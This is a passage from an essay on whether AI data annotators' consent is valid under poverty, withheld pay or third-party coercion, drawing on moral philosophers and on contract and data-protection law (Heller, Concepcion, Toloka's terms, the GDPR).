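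The patient's agreement to surgery matters, because a conscious, competent patient can refuse and the surgeon must then stop. Doctors may treat an unconscious patient in an emergency without consent, but that doesn't show that the surgeon can do without valid consent here. The emergency exception wouldn't help a vendor anyway, because the vendor uses Ruth's work for its own benefit.

Separating voluntariness from validity is more promising. Olsaretti argues that people can be held responsible for some of the bad consequences of their choices only if they chose voluntarily. The patient's consent can permit the operation without making her responsible for whatever the hospital charges. Ruth's agreement might likewise permit the vendor to use her ratings. But if she complained about low pay or about having to read disturbing text, the vendor could not dismiss the complaint just by pointing out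 that she had agreed.

Another of Olsaretti's answers concerns the terms of the deal. Bornschein describes an example by the philosopher Gordon Barnes in which a guide offers to let a lost traveler follow him out of a desert. The traveler has no alternative, but the offer is not unjust. Olsaretti agrees, and contrasts this guide with one who will help only if the traveler works for him at subsistence wages for ten years. She argues that the second guide contributes "intentionally and avoidably" to the traveler's being forced.

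Bornschein doubts this on the grounds that the traveler has no alternative only because he is lost, which the guide did not cause. Being lost explains why the traveler must accept some offer of help, but the guide chose to demand ten years of work for it. Olsaretti can therefore treat the surgeon as she treats the first guide. But since the two travelers are equally desperate, this answer requires her to explain the injustice by what the guide did as well as by the traveler's lack of options.

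### What the test implies for Ruth

In variant 1, where Ruth can rate freely and leave with her earnings, whether her choice is voluntary depends on how much her basic needs cost. Eight hours of the other work would pay her $12. If her basic needs cost $10 a day, she has an acceptable alternative and chooses the vendor's job voluntarily. If they cost $15, she has no acceptable alternative, and her choice is non-voluntary unless she would have taken the job even with one.

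Under that exception, better pay could make Ruth's choice voluntary even if her alternatives stayed just as bad. She might never rate answers for $3 an hour if she could already pay her bills, but she might happily do it for $10.

In variant 2, Ruth loses access to the work if she disagrees with too many reference answers, so the test applies to her individual ratings as well as to taking the job. If she needs $15 a day and, to keep the work, gives an answer she thinks is wrong, that answer is not voluntary. If she needs only $10, the same answer is voluntary but still insincere. A developer therefore cannot assume that a voluntary rating reflects what Ruth thinks.

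In variant 3, the vendor keeps $120 of Ruth's pay if she quits. By Olsaretti's test, she stays non-voluntarily if she needs that money for rent but voluntarily if she has enough savings to do without it, even though the vendor still threatens to keep money that belongs to her. As in *Slander*, the threat can invalidate her consent even when she could survive the loss. Zimmerman's conditions fit this variant better, because Ruth would strongly prefer to quit with her pay and the vendor could easily allow that but prevents it.

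### Whether the view would invalidate too many agreements

If every non-voluntary agreement were invalid, much of the paid work in poor countries would rest on invalid agreements. How much would depend on how many workers could meet their basic needs another way. Bornschein, too, argues that such a rule would hurt poor people, because courts could not enforce even a contract between two extremely poor parties if either had made it for lack of an acceptable alternative. He cites the economists Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo, who attribute the high interest rates that poor borrowers pay in developing countries partly to weak contract enforcement. The rule could also undermine a union contract that raised a worker's wages but required her to pay dues, if she had no acceptable alternative to the job.

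Olsaretti herself concludes that governments should regulate markets and fund a safety net so that everyone has acceptable options. Her view can therefore be put into practice without requiring courts to cancel poor people's contracts. Her conclusion also supports separating voluntariness from validity. A lack of acceptable alternatives can give Ruth a claim to better pay or public support while leaving her agreement valid as permission.

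Bornschein adds that employees who can quit at any time have not committed to future work, so there may be no obligation for a court to cancel. This applies to Ruth's labor in variant 1 but not to her ratings, because the vendor still has them after she quits and the developer may already have trained a model on them. Someone who wanted to limit what desperate people can sign away would therefore have more reason to object to the permanent transfer of her data than to the job.

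## The view that validity depends on who receives the consent

When the vendor withholds the pay of annotators who leave, the vendor applies the pressure but the developer gets the ratings. It seems wrong to say that this pressure invalidates Ruth's consent altogether, because then the developer would have no permission to use her ratings, even if it knew nothing about the withheld pay. It also seems wrong to say that the pressure invalidates only her consent to the vendor, because then any developer could get valid permission by leaving the threats to someone else.

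Philosophers call this problem third-party coercion. David Enoch's *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion* (2024) introduces it with three cases. In *Coercion*, Badguy threatens to beat up Goodguy unless Goodguy pays him. In *Bystander*, Badguy makes the same threat but tells Goodguy to pay a bystander, who knows nothing about the threat. In *Bodyguard*, Badguy threatens to beat up Goodguy, and Goodguy hires a bodyguard. In all three cases, Goodguy pays because of Badguy's wrongful threat. Yet Badguy has no right to the money he receives in *Coercion*, while the bodyguard is clearly entitled to his fee. Enoch is less sure about the bystander but thinks his case is closer to the bodyguard's.

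The puzzle arises because we tend to think coercion works like incompetence. A man too confused to agree to sell his house has not agreed to sell it to anyone, even an honest buyer. If threats worked the same way, Goodguy would not have agreed to anything, and the bodyguard could not keep his fee.

Enoch warns that the answer affects much more than bodyguards' fees. People often consent partly because of some injustice, as when a nurse takes night shifts because unjust housing laws have raised her rent. If we use a moral baseline, any such injustice can look like coercion by a third party, which would put almost all real-world consent in danger of being invalid.

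### Acting on invalid consent

Joseph Millum (2013), in *Consent Under Pressure*, avoids this problem by accepting that Badguy's threat invalidates Goodguy's consent but denying that a recipient always needs valid consent. He argues that consent is valid only if the person with the authority to decide makes the decision herself. Someone who makes a strong and illegitimate threat takes that decision from her, whoever benefits. In one of his cases, a coercer makes a woman give $500 to another man, who puts it in his mattress. When she escapes and asks for the money, he ought to return it. Millum takes this to show that her consent was invalid from the start.

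In another of Millum's cases, a coercer threatens to beat a woman up unless she gets a tattoo. She explains this to a tattoo artist, who cannot stop the threat, and asks him to go ahead. Millum considers her consent invalid but thinks the artist may tattoo her. His rule is that a recipient may act on coerced consent if and only if doing so is a reasonable joint decision, in which each person takes the other's point of view as seriously as their own.

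In his example, the coercer demands, under threat of a beating, that a woman sell her bike for $100. The buyer needs a bike to get to work and cannot afford to give $100 away. The woman would most like the buyer to give her the money and let her keep the bike. Her second choice is the sale, and her last is the beating she would get if he walked away. The buyer would rather buy the bike than walk away, and would rather walk away than give her the money. She can't reasonably accept the beating and he can't reasonably afford the gift, so they should agree on the sale. If the buyer could easily spare the $100, he would not be allowed to take the bike.

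Kiener (2022), in *Consenting Under Third-Party Coercion*, objects that Millum's joint decision is just valid consent under another name. The woman must request the tattoo, the artist must not control her choice, and the decision frees him from his duty not to tattoo her, as valid consent would. Kiener also doubts that the decision must take seriously the interests of the person who receives the consent. If the woman manipulated the artist into giving her a tattoo that put his own life at risk, she would have treated him badly, but he would not have wronged her.

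### Dougherty's two principles

Dougherty used the nightclub cases to argue that the validity of consent can depend on whether a threat is legitimate. The Complaint Principle develops this idea by treating consent as presumptively invalid if a person gives it only because someone has attached a penalty to refusing, and she has a legitimate complaint about how this penalty changes her incentives. Whoever attached the penalty need not be the person receiving the consent. The penalty also need not be too severe to resist, as Millum requires, as long as she consented because of it.

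Dougherty needs an exception for cases like the tattoo. Suppose a bully will smash a woman's vase unless a bystander smashes her teapot. The bystander cannot stop the bully, and the woman asks the bystander to smash the teapot. Under the Authorization Principle, her consent is valid because she sincerely wants the bystander to do this, given what the bystander cannot change.

In another case, a bully threatens to smash a woman's glasses unless she asks a stranger to pinch her. Asking saves her glasses whether or not the stranger pinches her, so she doesn't want to be pinched. Her request is therefore insincere and her consent is invalid.

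Bajaj and Tomlin (2023) ask in *Consenting Under Coercion* why consent should require a sincere wish only when a third party applies pressure. A man who answers "If you must" when a visitor asks to come in has given her permission, although he would prefer her to stay out. They argue that Dougherty confuses permission to do something with a reason to do it. A patient's consent to surgery removes a barrier to the operation, but the surgeon's reason to operate is her illness.

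### What the recipient owes

The other accounts look more closely at the recipient's behavior. Gerver (2021), in *Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, argues that coerced consent is valid if the person's options include everything the recipient has a duty to offer and exclude anything autonomy-reducing that he has a duty not to offer. The tattoo artist meets this standard because he has no better option to give, but he would fail it if he could easily stop the threat.

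In an article on refugees, Gerver suggests that people whom a government is forcing out may still validly consent to an organization's help in returning home, provided the organization first tries to end the coercion. In the 1990s, nongovernmental organizations working with Kurdish refugees from Iraq lobbied Turkey to grant them asylum, and helped them return only after the lobbying failed.

Bajaj and Tomlin's main objection concerns coercers who demand only that the victim consent. Their own example is more serious, but the pinching case has the same structure. Suppose the stranger promises not to pinch the woman whatever she says. He has now offered her everything he should, so on Gerver's account she seems to consent validly to a pinch. But he would lose this permission by pinching her, so he could never use it. Gerver denies that the consent is valid, but Bajaj and Tomlin can't see what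 in her account justifies this.

Kiener distinguishes consent "obtained by" coercion, which is invalid, from consent "merely motivated by" it, which is valid. A recipient obtains consent by coercion in any of three ways:

1. He applies the pressure himself or works with the person who does.
2. He exploits it to get something the coercer did not demand. A tattoo artist who charges five times the normal price because the woman is desperate has no valid consent to the price, though he may still have her consent to the tattoo.
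3. He helps it succeed by denying her a way out that would not cost him or others too much. The coercer might, for example, be a fan of the artist's work who would withdraw the threat after one phone call.

Kiener does not always excuse recipients who are unaware of the pressure. In one of his cases, an uncle coerces a woman into donating a kidney. The surgeon should have noticed but didn't, so he never spoke to her alone or offered to declare her unsuitable as a donor, which hospital policy allowed. Kiener considers her consent invalid.

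The distinction also appears in a debate about whether employees can voluntarily consent to a vaccine that their employer requires. Smith and Mackie draw on Kiener's work to argue that they can, according to the commentary *If consent under third-party coercion is voluntary, we should rethink informed consent*.

Enoch thinks Kiener judges the cases correctly but does not explain them. Kiener makes validity relative to the recipient, so the same words can be valid consent toward one person and invalid toward another, and Enoch wants to know why. The difficulty is clearest when a woman writes down her bank password at gunpoint and escapes, and the note then reaches a stranger who knows what happened. The stranger must not log in. Kiener's preferred solution is that logging in itself makes her consent invalid. He accepts the awkward result that her consent is either valid or indeterminate until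 the stranger logs in.

### Consent that is only partly valid

Bajaj and Tomlin reject the assumption that consent must be either valid or invalid. In their central case, a man threatens to kill a woman unless she has sex with a second man, who cannot stop him, and she agrees. They think the second man may act on her agreement because doing so will save her life, but they also think it would be insulting to call the sex fully consensual.

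They explain this by saying that coerced consent weakens a duty without removing it. Let $D$ be the strength of the second man's duty not to have sex with her without consent, $d$ its strength after she gives coerced consent, and $R$ the strength of his reason to save her life. Her consent makes the difference if

$$d < R < D$$

The duty outweighs his reason to act unless she agrees. If she does, he may act, but he still wrongs her and should regret that. If her agreement alone would satisfy the coercer, $R$ disappears and he must not touch her.

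Bajaj and Tomlin consider the objection that their account gives the victim less control. She may want to ensure that the second man does not wrong her, and on their account she can't. They reply that the usual view also limits her, since she cannot permit the act and still hold that it wrongs her. Enoch raises a different difficulty for any explanation that treats validity as a matter of degree. The client's consent to the bodyguard is entirely valid, so the puzzle remains even if other consent is only partly valid. Bajaj and Tomlin could answer that this case differs in kind from theirs because Badguy never demanded that Goodguy hire anyone.

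### Consenting to one thing rather than another

Enoch's own solution is contrastive consent, the view that a person always consents to one thing rather than another. Preferences work this way too. Someone with a toothache prefers seeing the dentist to staying in pain, but would rather not have had the toothache. Similarly, Goodguy consents to paying rather than taking a beating, but not to paying rather than keeping his money and being safe.

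To decide whether Goodguy's consent is valid, we need to know which comparison matters. According to Enoch, that depends on what Goodguy is entitled to from the particular recipient.

| Who receives the money | What Goodguy is entitled to from this person | Has he agreed to pay rather than have that? |
|---|---|---|
| Badguy | To keep his money and be safe | No |
| A bodyguard | No free protection | Yes, he pays rather than go unprotected |
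| A bystander who does not know of the threat | No protection from Badguy | Yes, he pays rather than take a beating |
| A bystander who knows | Safekeeping of the money until the danger passes | No |
| Badguy's accomplice | To keep his money and be safe | No |

This explains what Kiener left unexplained. Goodguy's consent to pay rather than take a beating is equally genuine whoever gets the money, but it is the relevant consent only for some recipients. Enoch can also explain why Goodguy might be proud of paying if paying was the safest choice for everyone, since Goodguy made that choice himself, even though Badguy had no right to force him to choose.

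The obvious worry is that validity now depends mostly on entitlements. Two people who disagree about what a recipient owes will disagree about whether the consent is valid, just as they would with a moral baseline. Enoch acknowledges that the emphasis on prior entitlements goes back to Nozick and claims only to have given it a better structure.

He also has to explain why an innocent recipient should return the $500 from his mattress if the consent was valid. He compares the recipient to someone who finds a stash of money and may take it, but must return it if the owner turns up. Millum's explanation is simpler because, on his view, the money never changed owners.

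### When the recipient knows about the pressure

The case of the bystander who knows about the threat is the most relevant to supply chains. Even if he can't stop Badguy, he can keep Goodguy safe by taking the money and returning it later. Enoch thinks he owes Goodguy this help if holding the money is little trouble. The bystander may not keep the money, because Goodguy agreed to give it up for good as an alternative to a beating, not as an alternative to having it held for him.

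Knowledge of the threat does not have this effect on the bodyguard, who had no duty to provide his service for free. But Enoch thinks that even the bodyguard loses his claim if he is "in cahoots" with Badguy. A recipient who knows of a threat, benefits from it and does nothing to remove it can owe the victim the option that the coercer took away, even if he and the coercer made no joint decision. Enoch also allows for borderline cases, such as a bodyguard who makes little effort to end threats because they are good for business. In these cases, the client's entitlement may be stronger or weaker, and the validity of the consent varies with it.

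Enoch says less about recipients who could have found out but didn't. Millum discusses medical researchers in Nigeria who ask a woman to join a study and are told that her husband makes such decisions. This might be how the couple normally decides things, or he might be threatening her. Millum argues that the researchers have a duty to learn more before they rely on her consent. This case and Kiener's surgeon case support adding a duty to investigate to Enoch's condition, because recipients could otherwise protect themselves by asking no questions.

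### The developer, the vendor and the annotator

What follows applies these philosophers' accounts to AI, which none of them was writing about. Ruth's consent is not invalid just because she may not know which developer will use her ratings. Enoch imagines that Goodguy gets a text message telling him to pay a stranger across the street. Goodguy agrees to the same thing whether the stranger is an innocent bystander or Badguy himself, but only the bystander can gain a right to the money. Ruth can likewise consent to "the client" using her work, and whether her consent is valid depends on who the client is and what it has done.

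Ruth's poverty is part of the background if neither the vendor nor the developer caused it. She may have a claim against her government to a fairer economy, but usually not against one company that buys ratings. The relevant comparison is between this job at $3 an hour and work elsewhere at $1.50, and she had that comparison in mind when she agreed. Enoch treats sweatshops the same way, but adds that the more a buyer cooperates with the system that keeps workers poor, the less it can rely on their consent.

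The penalties that the vendor sets are not background between Ruth and the vendor, but the developer may be able to treat them as background, depending on what it knows and what it could do. The developer is more like the man who buys the bike than the bodyguard, because it does not protect Ruth from anything and pays for something that she hands over under pressure from someone else. The man could proceed because he had no affordable way to help. A developer often has one, because it can make the prompt release of earned pay a condition of its contract. That need not cost much, since the vendor already owes Ruth the $120.

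If the vendor refuses, the developer could pay annotators directly or leave. Leaving may be worse for Ruth, who could lose both the $3 job and her $120. Gerver's discussion of refugee organizations suggests that the developer should try to end the pressure before deciding whether to continue.

The hardest case is a developer that never asks for penalties but sets a price and a deadline that lead to them. Suppose it wants 40,000 comparisons by Friday, and the vendor will miss the deadline if many annotators quit before then. If Ruth's work is still worth $8 an hour to the vendor after other costs, the vendor has $5 an hour left after paying her and could offer a bonus to everyone who stays until Friday. Withholding their pay instead would be the vendor's own choice.

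Suppose the developer's price leaves the vendor only $3.10 an hour after other costs, so any bonus above 10 cents would lose it money. The vendor could turn the contract down, but if it accepts, withholding pay is one of the few ways it can keep people until Friday. A developer that knows the business could foresee this.

Under Kiener's three conditions, the developer has not threatened Ruth, and it wants nothing from her beyond what the vendor already demands. But it may be helping the pressure succeed, because it could extend the deadline or pay more. Whether it must do either depends on the cost, and Kiener deliberately leaves open how much cost is reasonable. A few extra days might cost almost nothing, while doubling the price might end the project. In a later article on economic pressure, Kiener (2026) mentions manipulating supply, demand or contract terms so that someone feels she has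 no viable alternative. Setting a low price is not manipulation in itself, since most buyers try to pay less.

Enoch's account is clearer in extreme cases. If a careful vendor could meet the developer's terms without withholding pay, and the developer has no reason to suspect that its vendor withholds pay, the penalty counts as a background circumstance for the developer. If the terms leave vendors no realistic way to perform without such penalties, and the developer knows this and benefits, the developer resembles the accomplice more than the bystander. It can't treat the vendor's rules as beyond its control, because its own terms helped produce them. Many real contracts probably fall between these cases. For those, Enoch's idea of stronger and weaker entitlements describes the developer's position but doesn't settle whether it has permission.

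### Two accounts of Ruth's consent

Enoch's and Dougherty's accounts differ most over a developer that knows nothing. They agree on variant 1, where Ruth rates freely and keeps her earnings if she quits. Enoch would treat her other job as background. Dougherty's Complaint Principle does not apply because nobody has attached a penalty to refusing. However, Dougherty suggests that some exploitative offers might invalidate consent if the person has a legitimate complaint against receiving them.

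In variant 2, Ruth loses access to the work if she disagrees with too many reference answers. If her role is extension, she has no right to keep the job while doing it badly, and her consent is valid on both accounts. The accounts give different verdicts if the vendor promised that she could disagree honestly and she then submits an answer she thinks is wrong. She chose to submit it over losing her job, but not over giving her own answer and keeping the job, which is the option the vendor owes her. Her consent to the vendor is therefore invalid on Enoch's account. If the developer wrote the reference answers and knows that the vendor drops people for disagreeing with them, it owes her that option too. If it doesn't know that the vendor does this, it has her permission to use the answer.

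Dougherty's principles apply regardless of what the developer knows. Ruth has a legitimate complaint about the penalty, and submitting the answer is enough to protect her job. She does not want the developer to train a model on it, just as the woman who asks for a pinch does not want one. The developer therefore lacks valid permission to use that answer, although it may have permission to use the answers she gave sincerely.

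In variant 3, the vendor keeps Ruth's $120 if she quits. This affects only the ratings she gives after she would otherwise have left. Enoch would say that, for those ratings, she has not validly consented to the vendor. He would say she has validly consented to a developer that doesn't know about this condition, but not to one that knows, benefits and could easily require the vendor to pay her.

For Dougherty, the answer depends on whether Ruth wants the developer to use her ratings. If the vendor pays her once she submits them, she may not care what happens next, so even an uninformed developer lacks valid permission. If the vendor pays her only after the developer accepts the batch, she wants the developer to accept it. That can authorize the developer to go ahead, but only if the developer has no control over the withheld pay, because otherwise she would rather it got her money released.

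An uninformed developer is not necessarily to blame on either account, so the difference between the accounts matters mainly once the developer finds out. If it has not yet used the ratings, it can stop and ask the annotators again after the vendor has paid them. If it has already trained a model on the ratings, it is more like the man with the $500 if he had spent the money before the woman asked for it. Millum thinks it is unclear whether he would then have to repay her. The man and the woman both have a complaint against the coercer, and someone has to work out how they should share the loss.

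## What courts and regulators do with take-it-or-leave-it consent

Courts usually hold people to agreements they could not negotiate and may never have read. When the result is harsh, judges tend to strike out a particular term and enforce the rest. European data protection law is stricter and requires a company that relies on a person's consent to be able to show that the person was free to refuse. Most of the leading cases concern furniture, cruise tickets and food delivery, but annotators accept the same kind of contract.

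### Why courts enforce contracts that nobody negotiated

A contract of adhesion is a standard contract that one side drafts and the other can only accept or refuse. Friedrich Kessler's 1943 article "Contracts of Adhesion" is the classic legal analysis. Kessler accepted that standard terms save money, since a company that uses the same contract for everyone can calculate its risks, and that competition may lead companies to pass the savings on. But customers often cannot shop around for better terms, because the seller has a monopoly or all its competitors use the same clauses. Kessler thought that freedom of contract then lets powerful firms make rules for everyone who depends on them.

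Kessler also criticized the way judges softened take-it-or-leave-it contracts. A judge who disliked an insurance clause would declare it ambiguous and read it against the insurer, while claiming to respect what the parties had agreed. Kessler wanted judges to protect what the weaker side could reasonably expect from the deal, and to admit that they were doing so.

In *Carnival Cruise Lines v. Shute* (1991), the US Supreme Court voted seven to two to enforce a ticket clause that the passengers had no chance to negotiate. Eulala Shute, who lived in Washington State, slipped on a deck mat during a cruise off the Mexican coast and sued near her home. Her ticket, which Carnival had mailed after she and her husband paid a travel agent, required passengers to sue in Florida. The Court held that a term can be valid even if nobody bargained over it, although judges must check it for basic fairness.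 It reasoned that a cruise line with passengers from many places has a good reason to want its lawsuits in one court, and that the savings lead to lower fares. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in dissent that many passengers see the clause only after paying, when canceling may cost them the fare.

A vendor that saves money through a one-sided clause has to pass some of the savings to annotators only if it competes for them. If many people want the work, the vendor can keep the money or charge developers less.

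### When judges refuse to enforce a term

Under the doctrine of unconscionability, courts refuse to enforce a grossly unfair bargain or term made between unequal parties. The best-known American case is *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.* (1965). For five years, Ora Lee Williams had bought household goods on installments from a store in Washington, D.C. The store's contract spread each payment across everything she had bought, so she owned nothing outright until she had paid for all of it. She had paid about $1,400 of some $1,800 when she fell behind, shortly after buying a $514.95 stereo. The store, which knew she was raising seven children on $218 a month in public assistance, tried to take everything back.

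The appeals court held that judges may refuse to enforce a contract if one side had no meaningful choice and the terms unreasonably favor the other. It returned the case to the trial court to decide whether Williams's contract met this description. Because the test requires both conditions, a person with no real choice can still make a binding agreement on fair terms. This avoids the problem that the surgery patient's case poses for Olsaretti's definition of voluntariness.

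California's Supreme Court applied the doctrine to employment in *Armendariz v. Foundation Health Psychcare Services* (2000). When they applied for their jobs, two employees had agreed to take any claim of wrongful dismissal to arbitration, a private proceeding in which a paid arbitrator replaces the judge and jury. The employer had not agreed to arbitrate its claims against them, and the contract limited the damages they could win. The court observed that few people can turn down a job because of an arbitration clause.

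The court allowed such clauses, but for claims under the state's antidiscrimination law it required a neutral arbitrator, adequate access to evidence, a written decision, every remedy that a court could give, and no costs that an employee would not face in court. It also used a sliding scale: the harsher the term, the less evidence of pressure or surprise the court needed to reject it. The employer's agreement was so one-sided that the court threw out the whole arbitration clause.

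Federal law limits states' power to refuse to enforce arbitration terms in take-it-or-leave-it contracts. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), Vincent and Liza Concepcion complained that AT&T had charged them $30.22 in sales tax on a phone it advertised as free. Their contract required individual arbitration, but they joined a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. California's courts treated bans on class actions as unconscionable in many consumer contracts where each customer had lost only a small sum. The US Supreme Court held, five to four, that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides this rule. States can still apply general defenses such as fraud, duress and unconscionability, but not in ways that interfere with the basic features of arbitration.

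AT&T's clause was generous for its kind, promising at least $7,500 to a customer who won more in arbitration than the company's last settlement offer. But Justice Stephen Breyer pointed out in dissent that hardly any lawyer would take a $30.22 case. In *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018), the Court also enforced agreements that required employees to arbitrate individually. If a vendor kept $120 from each of 1,000 American annotators, a class action could seek $120,000, but few of them would pursue $120 in individual arbitration.

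### A US$14,500 fee to challenge a fee

Canadian law makes it easier for weaker parties to challenge take-it-or-leave-it contracts. The central case is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2020). David Heller delivered food in Toronto through Uber's app. To use the app, he had to accept Uber's standard agreement, which sent all disputes to mediation and arbitration in the Netherlands. Starting that process cost US$14,500 in fees, not counting lawyers or travel. In 2017 he began a class action claiming that Uber had violated Ontario's employment standards law, and Uber asked the court to stop the case because of the arbitration clause.

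A comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, also titled *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller*, says Heller earned 400 to 600 Canadian dollars (C$) for a week of 40 to 50 hours. At those rates, he would earn C$20,800 to C$31,200 in a full year. The fee was roughly C$19,000, or about 60 to 90 percent of those yearly earnings.

The Supreme Court first had to decide whether a court or an arbitrator should rule on the clause's validity. Canadian courts normally let the arbitrator rule first. Under that rule, Heller would have had to pay the US$14,500 arbitration fee before he could argue that it was unfair. The majority therefore made an exception that lets a court decide the challenge when there is a real prospect that an arbitrator never will.

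It then applied a test with two parts:

1. There must be unequal bargaining power, which means that one side cannot adequately protect its own interests when the contract is made.
2. This inequality must produce an improvident bargain, one that unduly benefits the stronger side or unduly harms the weaker one.

The majority judged the bargain as it stood when Heller agreed to it. It did not require proof that Uber had meant to take advantage of him, that the imbalance was overwhelming, or that the deal was grossly unfair. The trial judge had ruled for Uber partly because he was not persuaded that it had preyed on Heller, but the majority's test made this irrelevant.

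Heller met both conditions. He could not negotiate, Uber understood the contract far better than he did, and nobody in his position could be expected to know that the arbitration clause required a US$14,500 fee to pursue any claim. The fee was out of proportion to any award he was likely to win. The majority concluded that his rights under the contract were "illusory" and that the clause was invalid.

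Eight of the nine judges ruled for Heller, but Justice Russell Brown did so for a different reason from the majority. He would have struck out the clause because it denied access to justice, which he thought was contrary to public policy regardless of how equal the parties were. He warned that the majority had greatly expanded unconscionability without explaining how to apply it. Justice Suzanne Côté, who dissented, would have sent the case to arbitration if Uber advanced the money to start it. She called the majority's threshold for inequality "so low as to be practically meaningless" for standard contracts.

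The *Harvard Law Review* comment agrees with the critics about the wording of the test. Most standard contracts are hard to read and closed to negotiation, so these features do little to help a court decide which ones to refuse to enforce. The majority cited American law in support, but the comment argues that American courts differ widely and that few would find unfair pressure or surprise in a contract just because it is a standard form. Some courts also consider whether the person had time to read the contract, badly needed the goods, or was dealing with a monopoly.

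These criticisms are stronger against the majority's test than against the result, since Brown's narrower reasoning was enough to decide Heller's case. The choice between the two approaches would matter more to annotators than it did to Heller. A court could use Brown's reasoning to strike out a clause that keeps annotators from enforcing their rights. Annotators might also be able to use the majority's test to challenge terms on withheld pay or the ownership of their ratings, if those terms were one-sided enough.

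### Why poverty alone is not economic duress

Unconscionability concerns a bad bargain between unequal parties, while economic duress concerns how one party obtained the other's agreement. *Economic duress as contextual disqualification* (Kiener and Patterson, 2026) describes the test that American courts use for duress. To escape a contract, a person must show that a threat or other act by the other side was improper or wrongful and left them no reasonable alternative to giving in.

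Financial trouble that the other side did not cause is therefore not enough to prove duress. Kiener and Patterson cite *Zuckerman v. Metropolitan Museum of Art* (2018), which shows how strictly courts can apply this rule. Paul Leffmann, a Jewish refugee from Germany, sold a Picasso in 1938 to pay for his escape from Fascist Italy. His family later sued the museum for the painting. The trial court rejected the duress claim because the buyers had not created the danger he was in. An appeals court upheld the dismissal on the different ground that the family had waited too long to sue.

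Kiener and Patterson defend the general rule with Wertheimer's argument that people in desperate circumstances most need the power to make binding agreements. They also reject the old judicial idea that duress destroys a person's free will, since someone who hands over money at gunpoint still makes a deliberate choice. Dougherty's nightclub cases show that the amount of pressure cannot determine whether consent is valid. Kiener and Patterson's explanation rests on the stronger side's conduct. A party that breaks the norms for obtaining consent disqualifies itself from claiming rights under the contract. Their account can be no clearer than those norms, and people disagree about some of them, such as how hard a buyer may bargain with someone who is desperate.

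Withholding money already owed is a clearer case of duress. In *Rich & Whillock v. Ashton Development* (1984), a California excavation firm was owed about $72,000. The companies that owed the money knew the firm would go under without it and offered $50,000, take it or leave it. The firm signed, but the court found economic duress and did not hold the firm to the settlement.

### What annotators agree to

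Toloka's (2026) terms of use for its annotation platforms, including Mindrift, are a contract of adhesion. People accept them by clicking a button, registering or using the site. Toloka can change most of the terms by giving notice, and anyone who keeps working after that has accepted the new version. Contributors agree that the payment for each task is "adequate and sufficient".

Toloka or its customer can reject work that fails to meet the instructions and that they cannot use, and then pay nothing for it. If part of the work is usable, the contributor receives part of the pay. Contributors have seven days to object, but Toloka and the customer make the decision. As the terms are worded, contributors transfer all rights in their work as soon as they create it, so they do not own even the answers they are not paid for.

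Other terms are better for contributors, who may work for competitors, decline any task, and refuse explicit material without penalty. They can close their accounts at any time, and if Toloka ends the contract for its own convenience, it still owes any undisputed payment for accepted work. The contract does not contain the rule in Ruth's variant 3, where the vendor keeps the earned pay of anyone who quits.

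Contributors in the United States must also take most disputes to individual arbitration and give up class actions. The clause is very different from Uber's. The hearing takes place near the city where the contributor last worked, normally before a retired judge. Both sides can obtain evidence, the arbitrator can award any individual remedy and must give written reasons, and Toloka covers the costs specific to arbitration where the law requires it. These features closely match the *Armendariz* conditions, but the clause keeps the ban on class actions, which *Concepcion* protects. OpenTrain AI, a marketplace for AI training work, has a similar ban in its *Terms of Service* (2026), but lets people opt out of arbitration where the law permits. On this evidence, court decisions improve standard terms, but only on the points courts have ruled on.

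Australia has tried to control such terms by statute. *Regulating the Fairness of Work Contracts in the Gig Economy* (Stewart and Williams, 2023) compares platforms' contracts with the country's unfair terms law, which covers independent contractors with standard contracts. A term is unfair if it significantly unbalances the parties' rights and obligations, could harm the weaker side, and is not reasonably needed to protect a legitimate interest of the stronger side. The stronger side has to prove that need. The statute lists examples of suspect terms, such as those that let only one party change the contract, end it or decide whether someone has broken it, or that limit the other party's right to sue.

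Stewart and Williams found many terms of these kinds in platforms' contracts, though they do not suggest that a court would strike down every one. Platforms also risked little by using an unfair term until reforms introduced penalties in November 2023, because before then a court could void the term but not fine the company for including it.

They also report a 2019 survey of Australian internet users that asked those who did platform work about their terms. Almost 30 percent said the platform had changed their contract, and another 27 percent did not know whether it had. About a third did not know whether the platform had a procedure for settling disputes. The respondents did all kinds of platform work, so the figures are only a rough guide to annotators. Still, the figures make it hard to treat continued use of a platform as proof that people have agreed to new terms.

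Nobody can use the statute to challenge a contract's price or main subject. Ruth could object to a term that let the vendor cut her pay at will, but not to the $3 an hour she accepted. Stewart and Williams also doubt that Australian judges would follow *Heller*, because Australian courts have generally held that unequal bargaining power alone does not make a contract unconscionable.

### Lawsuits over annotators' pay

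Workers who want to challenge their pay rate usually have to argue that they are employees. Employees have a right to the minimum wage even if they agreed to less, so a court that accepts the argument doesn't need to decide whether their agreement was voluntary. Heller was trying to bring this type of claim when Uber invoked its arbitration clause.

Annotators have made similar arguments. *Scale AI under fire in suit filed by former worker* covers a lawsuit in which a former worker accuses Scale AI, the vendor behind the annotation platform Outlier, of strictly controlling its workers while paying them less than a living wage and denying them the protections of labor law. Scale declined to comment on the litigation but said it was committed to complying with all applicable laws. According to the Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps*, the law firm Clarkson represents workers in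 lawsuits against Scale and several similar platforms. The alleged working conditions matter here only because they help determine who counts as an employee.

In California, where Scale has its headquarters, the law generally presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade in the same kind of work. Toloka's terms have contributors affirm all three. A California court would still look at what happens in practice, so clicking "I agree" would not by itself make someone a contractor if they spend every day following a vendor's detailed instructions.

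Vendors can also use arbitration clauses to keep such disputes out of court. Toloka's clause expressly covers claims that a contributor is really an employee. Under *Concepcion* and *Epic Systems*, courts will often enforce the ban on class actions, so each person may have to prove the same facts in a separate proceeding.

### Europe's demand that consent be free

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is stricter about standard terms. Article 4(11) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes. Under Article 7(4), authorities must consider, above all, whether a company made a contract conditional on consent to data use that the contract does not require. Recital 43, part of the preamble that guides interpretation, adds that consent should not serve as a legal ground where there is a clear imbalance between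 the two sides. Its example is a public authority, but Europe's data protection regulators apply the same reasoning to employers.

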